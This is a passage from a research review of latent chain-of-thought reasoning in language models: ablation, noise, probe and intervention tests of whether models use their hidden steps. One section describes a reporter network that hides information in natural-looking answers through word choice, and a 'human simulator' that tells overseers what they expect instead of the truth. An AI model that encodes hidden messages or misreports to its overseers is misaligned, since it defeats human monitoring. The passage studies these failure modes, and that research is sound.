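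On the same mathematics data, GPT-2 reached 48.1% accuracy with MUX, 44.1% with written steps, and 42.6% with SIM-CoT, which uses a text decoder. When Suleymanzade and colleagues gave every word equal weight, which discards the order, accuracy on Llama-3.2-1B fell only from 57.2% to 54.2%. They suggest that the order of such simple calculations is often easy to guess.

The best choice may also depend on what the states are for. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) studied a language model that generates text by gradually removing noise from vectors. It found that a loss for recovering hidden states produced better text than a loss for recovering words, and that using both gave worse results than using the hidden-state loss alone.

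All the methods that tie latent steps to written ones need examples of the right steps for each problem. With a decoder, the designer doesn't have to specify the activations but still has to specify what the decoder should output.

A model may not use the text that can be decoded from its latent states. When Chen and colleagues added the text-recovery loss to training on the answer alone, without stages, accuracy was 18.2%, no better than without the loss. The latent states held enough information for the decoder to recover the text, but the rest of the model apparently produced its answers without using them.

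### Whether models use their latent steps

The simplest test is to remove the latent steps and see whether the answers get worse. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) did this with two well-known methods in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. Coconut introduces latent steps in stages, while CODI trains a model's state after latent reasoning to match its state after written reasoning. As a control, they trained a model in the same stages as Coconut but fed it learned placeholder tokens instead of its hidden states. The figures show accuracy first with the latent steps and then without them.

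| Model | Finding a path through a graph | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% |
| Coconut with the stages partly mixed | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% |
| Placeholder tokens | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% |

Most of the models did not need their latent steps for the graph problems, but Coconut and CODI clearly relied on them for arithmetic. Oddly, removing the steps improved arithmetic for the model in the second row. When Aswal and colleagues copied latent states from one problem into a run on another, the copied states strongly affected this model's arithmetic answers, so a latent step can influence an answer without improving it.

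In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) added noise to the vectors in the latent steps. The noise was more than 100 times as large as the vectors, but Coconut on Llama-3.2-1B still solved about 20% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 34% without noise. Similar noise in a written chain of thought reduced accuracy to almost zero.

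Of the four methods they tested, only CoLaR depended heavily on its latent steps for both arithmetic and logic. CoLaR trains each vector to match an average over several consecutive words, much like the fixed embeddings that lowered accuracy in Chen and colleagues' experiment. SIM-CoT requires that text be recoverable from its latent steps, yet noise hardly affected it on the logic problems. The most accurate training method may therefore not be the one that makes a model rely most on its latent steps. Cui and colleagues also found that strong supervision makes it harder for a latent state to keep several possible next steps open.

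In models that reason about images, each latent vector often has a target, such as the embedding of an enlarged part of the picture. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, replaced these vectors with zeros, noise or vectors from an unrelated image, or skipped them. For each of the four methods on both benchmarks, at least one of these changes left accuracy within two percentage points of normal. Supplying the correct vectors barely helped. The models could already get the same information from the picture, so the vectors were largely redundant.

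Viveiros and colleagues built puzzles about rotating *Tetris*-like shapes to give a model a reason to use its latent vectors. They took the target vectors from a picture that showed the rotation. The model solved 86% of the puzzles when given the correct vectors, but only 33% with the vectors it generated itself, compared with 25% for guessing. Its own vectors were nearly identical from one puzzle to the next, so the model had not learned to produce the right ones, even with a known target and a reason to use it.

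### A discriminator for latent thoughts

No one appears to have published work that trains a latent chain of thought against a discriminator. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) does use a discriminator, but its discriminator is a language model that evaluates whether written reasoning steps are sound.

The closest method for latent states is EBM-CoT, by Chen, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Think Consistently, Reason Efficiently*. It trains a network to give each latent thought a score, called its energy, which should be low for coherent thoughts and high for implausible ones. Before the language model uses a thought, EBM-CoT moves it a few small steps towards lower energy, with some random noise:

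l′ = l − η ∇E(l) + √(2η) ε

where l is the thought, η is the step size and ε is Gaussian noise. This resembles the way a discriminator's gradient moves activations, but EBM-CoT also makes the adjustment when the finished system is answering questions. It learns from contrasting versions of the model's own latent thoughts instead of an outside collection of good ones. Its designers report better accuracy on mathematics, commonsense and symbolic problems, and a smaller gap between one attempt and the combined result of ten. The language model still writes out its reasoning after the latent thoughts, however, so this is an easier case than replacing the written steps completely.

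A discriminator might help with the collapse that Viveiros and colleagues found. On photographs, one model's generated vectors had an average similarity of 0.98 to each other, compared with 0.60 for the correct vectors, so the two sets would be easy to tell apart. But a discriminator given only the vectors would also accept a realistic vector that belonged to a different problem.

### Routing knowledge through readable answers

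A model can bypass a latent state when it has another way to reach the answer. One proposal for the diamond vault problem removes the other route by dividing the predictor into two networks. The first, the reporter, receives the start of a video and answers questions about it. The second must predict the rest of the video from those answers alone. The reporter also trains on questions that people have answered, which should keep its language close to theirs.

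Suppose a thief has swapped the diamond for a glass copy, and the copy later falls and shatters. A human simulator, which gives the answers a viewer would give, reports a diamond, so the second network fails to predict the broken glass. A direct translator reports the copy, so the second network predicts better. Training therefore favours the direct translator if the training videos include enough cases where facts people would miss have visible consequences.

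The weakness is that the two networks, like CycleGAN's, can hide information in ordinary-looking output. If the reporter can phrase each answer in 16 equally acceptable ways, its choice of wording can carry 4 bits, so 1,000 answers can carry 500 bytes. It can also hide information in its answers to questions that people cannot answer, because nobody would notice if those answers were arbitrary. The second network might ask what each part of the picture looks like and rebuild the input from the answers. It could then infer from that what had happened, while the reporter continued to give the answers a person would expect.

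The proposal's remedies are to penalise long or unpredictable answers and to train a discriminator on human questions and answers. These would discourage strange wording but would not rule out a code that used natural sentences. Strict limits on the answers could also make the predictions worse.

*Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026) takes a milder approach with PLaT, whose decoder can turn a model's latent plans into text for inspection. The model's reasoning does not have to pass through this text, so reading the text does not interrupt the reasoning, but it may also omit things that affect the answer.

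### Probes

A probe trained on a frozen layer can miss information that is present in a form it cannot read. In Berthelot and colleagues' experiment, a single-layer classifier identified only 22.7% of house numbers from the plain autoencoder's codes, slightly fewer than the 23.5% it identified from raw pixels. The decoder could presumably still redraw the digits from those codes. The classifier reached 85.1% with ACAI's codes, so they made the digits much easier to read, but they did not necessarily contain more information.

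The network may not use the information that a probe decodes from it. Earlier researchers had decoded intermediate results of calculations from CODI's latent states and concluded that the model used those states as a scratchpad. Aswal and colleagues decoded such results even more often from the model with placeholder tokens, which lacked the feedback that was supposed to produce them. Running the same probe on a suitable control can catch this mistake with little extra work.

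Chen and colleagues also trained a probe to recover the written steps from frozen latent states. It worked best on the most accurate models, and worse on later steps than on earlier ones. But the probe was a GPT-2 decoder, much like the one used to train their most accurate model, so that model had an advantage. Their comparison on the logic puzzles is stronger evidence because neither method used a decoder. The probe's loss there was 0.434 for staged training and 0.546 for training on the answer alone.

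### Transfer to new tasks

A layer can also be tested on tasks or data that weren't used to train it. Suleymanzade and colleagues trained models on one collection of mathematics problems and tested them on three others. With GPT-2, MUX scored 45.0% on one of these, compared with 41.8% for written steps, and also did slightly better on the other two. This makes it less likely that MUX had only learned the peculiarities of its training problems.

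A transfer test can miss a shortcut that works on both the old and the new tasks. For example, a network that confuses a diamond with the image of a diamond would pass every test that includes no fakes. The test also measures how useful a representation is, rather than what it means. A representation that mixes size and hue can support a linear classifier just as well as one that separates them.

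### Interventions

Intervening on a network's activations, by changing them and measuring the effect on its behaviour, can show whether the network uses them, but the result depends on how unnatural the change is. For one version of an image-reasoning model called Monet, Viveiros and colleagues found that replacing the latent vectors with zeros cut accuracy from 76% to 41%, while skipping the vectors gave 78%. The zeros had evidently disrupted the model, and someone who tried only zeros would have concluded that it needed its latent reasoning.

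Vectors from an unrelated image, which gave 75%, are a fairer replacement because they are realistic but uninformative. Aswal and colleagues' method of copying states between problems has the same advantage.

An intervention can also miss something the network normally uses. If two parts of a network can each compute the answer, removing one may have no effect because the other takes over. Even a large effect does not show what a state represents. Changing the state might alter the answer because the state holds an intermediate result or a shortcut that is usually right.

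### Synthetic data with known factors

When researchers generate the data themselves, they know the factors behind each example and can compare a layer with those factors directly. Berthelot and colleagues could measure smoothness in the line test because only the angle varied. For house numbers and photographs, they had no such measure and could only look at the blends. Viveiros and colleagues could supply good vectors for the rotation puzzles, so they could tell whether a failure came from ignoring good vectors or producing bad ones.

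The results may not carry over to real data. A line with one varying angle is much simpler than a street scene, and Locatello and colleagues found that good settings hardly transferred even between datasets with known factors. The designer's list of factors may also leave out the one that matters. For example, if the camera always works in a synthetic vault, we can't tell whether a unit represents the diamond or its image.

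### Keeping the check out of training

The discriminator used in training cannot show whether the layer has improved, because the network has learned to fool it either way. The same is true of any other training loss. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) points out that several studies of latent visual reasoning use similarity to a target both to train the latent vectors and to judge their quality.

The rotation puzzles show how misleading that could be. The correct vectors for different puzzles have an average cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. A model that produced the average correct vector for every puzzle would have a similarity of about 0.95 to the right answer (since 0.95² is roughly 0.90), even though its vectors would contain no information about the particular puzzle.

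A separate judge avoids this problem, as when Jiang and colleagues compared GANPO's discriminator with a much stronger reward model. But the judge has to stay separate from training. If designers test hundreds of versions with the same probe and keep the best-scoring one, they are in effect training on the probe, and they need a new test for the final version.

Berthelot and colleagues trained their classifier at the same time as the autoencoder, but did not let the classifier's loss change the encoder. If they had, the encoder would have learned from the digit labels, and the 85.1% would not have measured what the encoder could learn without labels.
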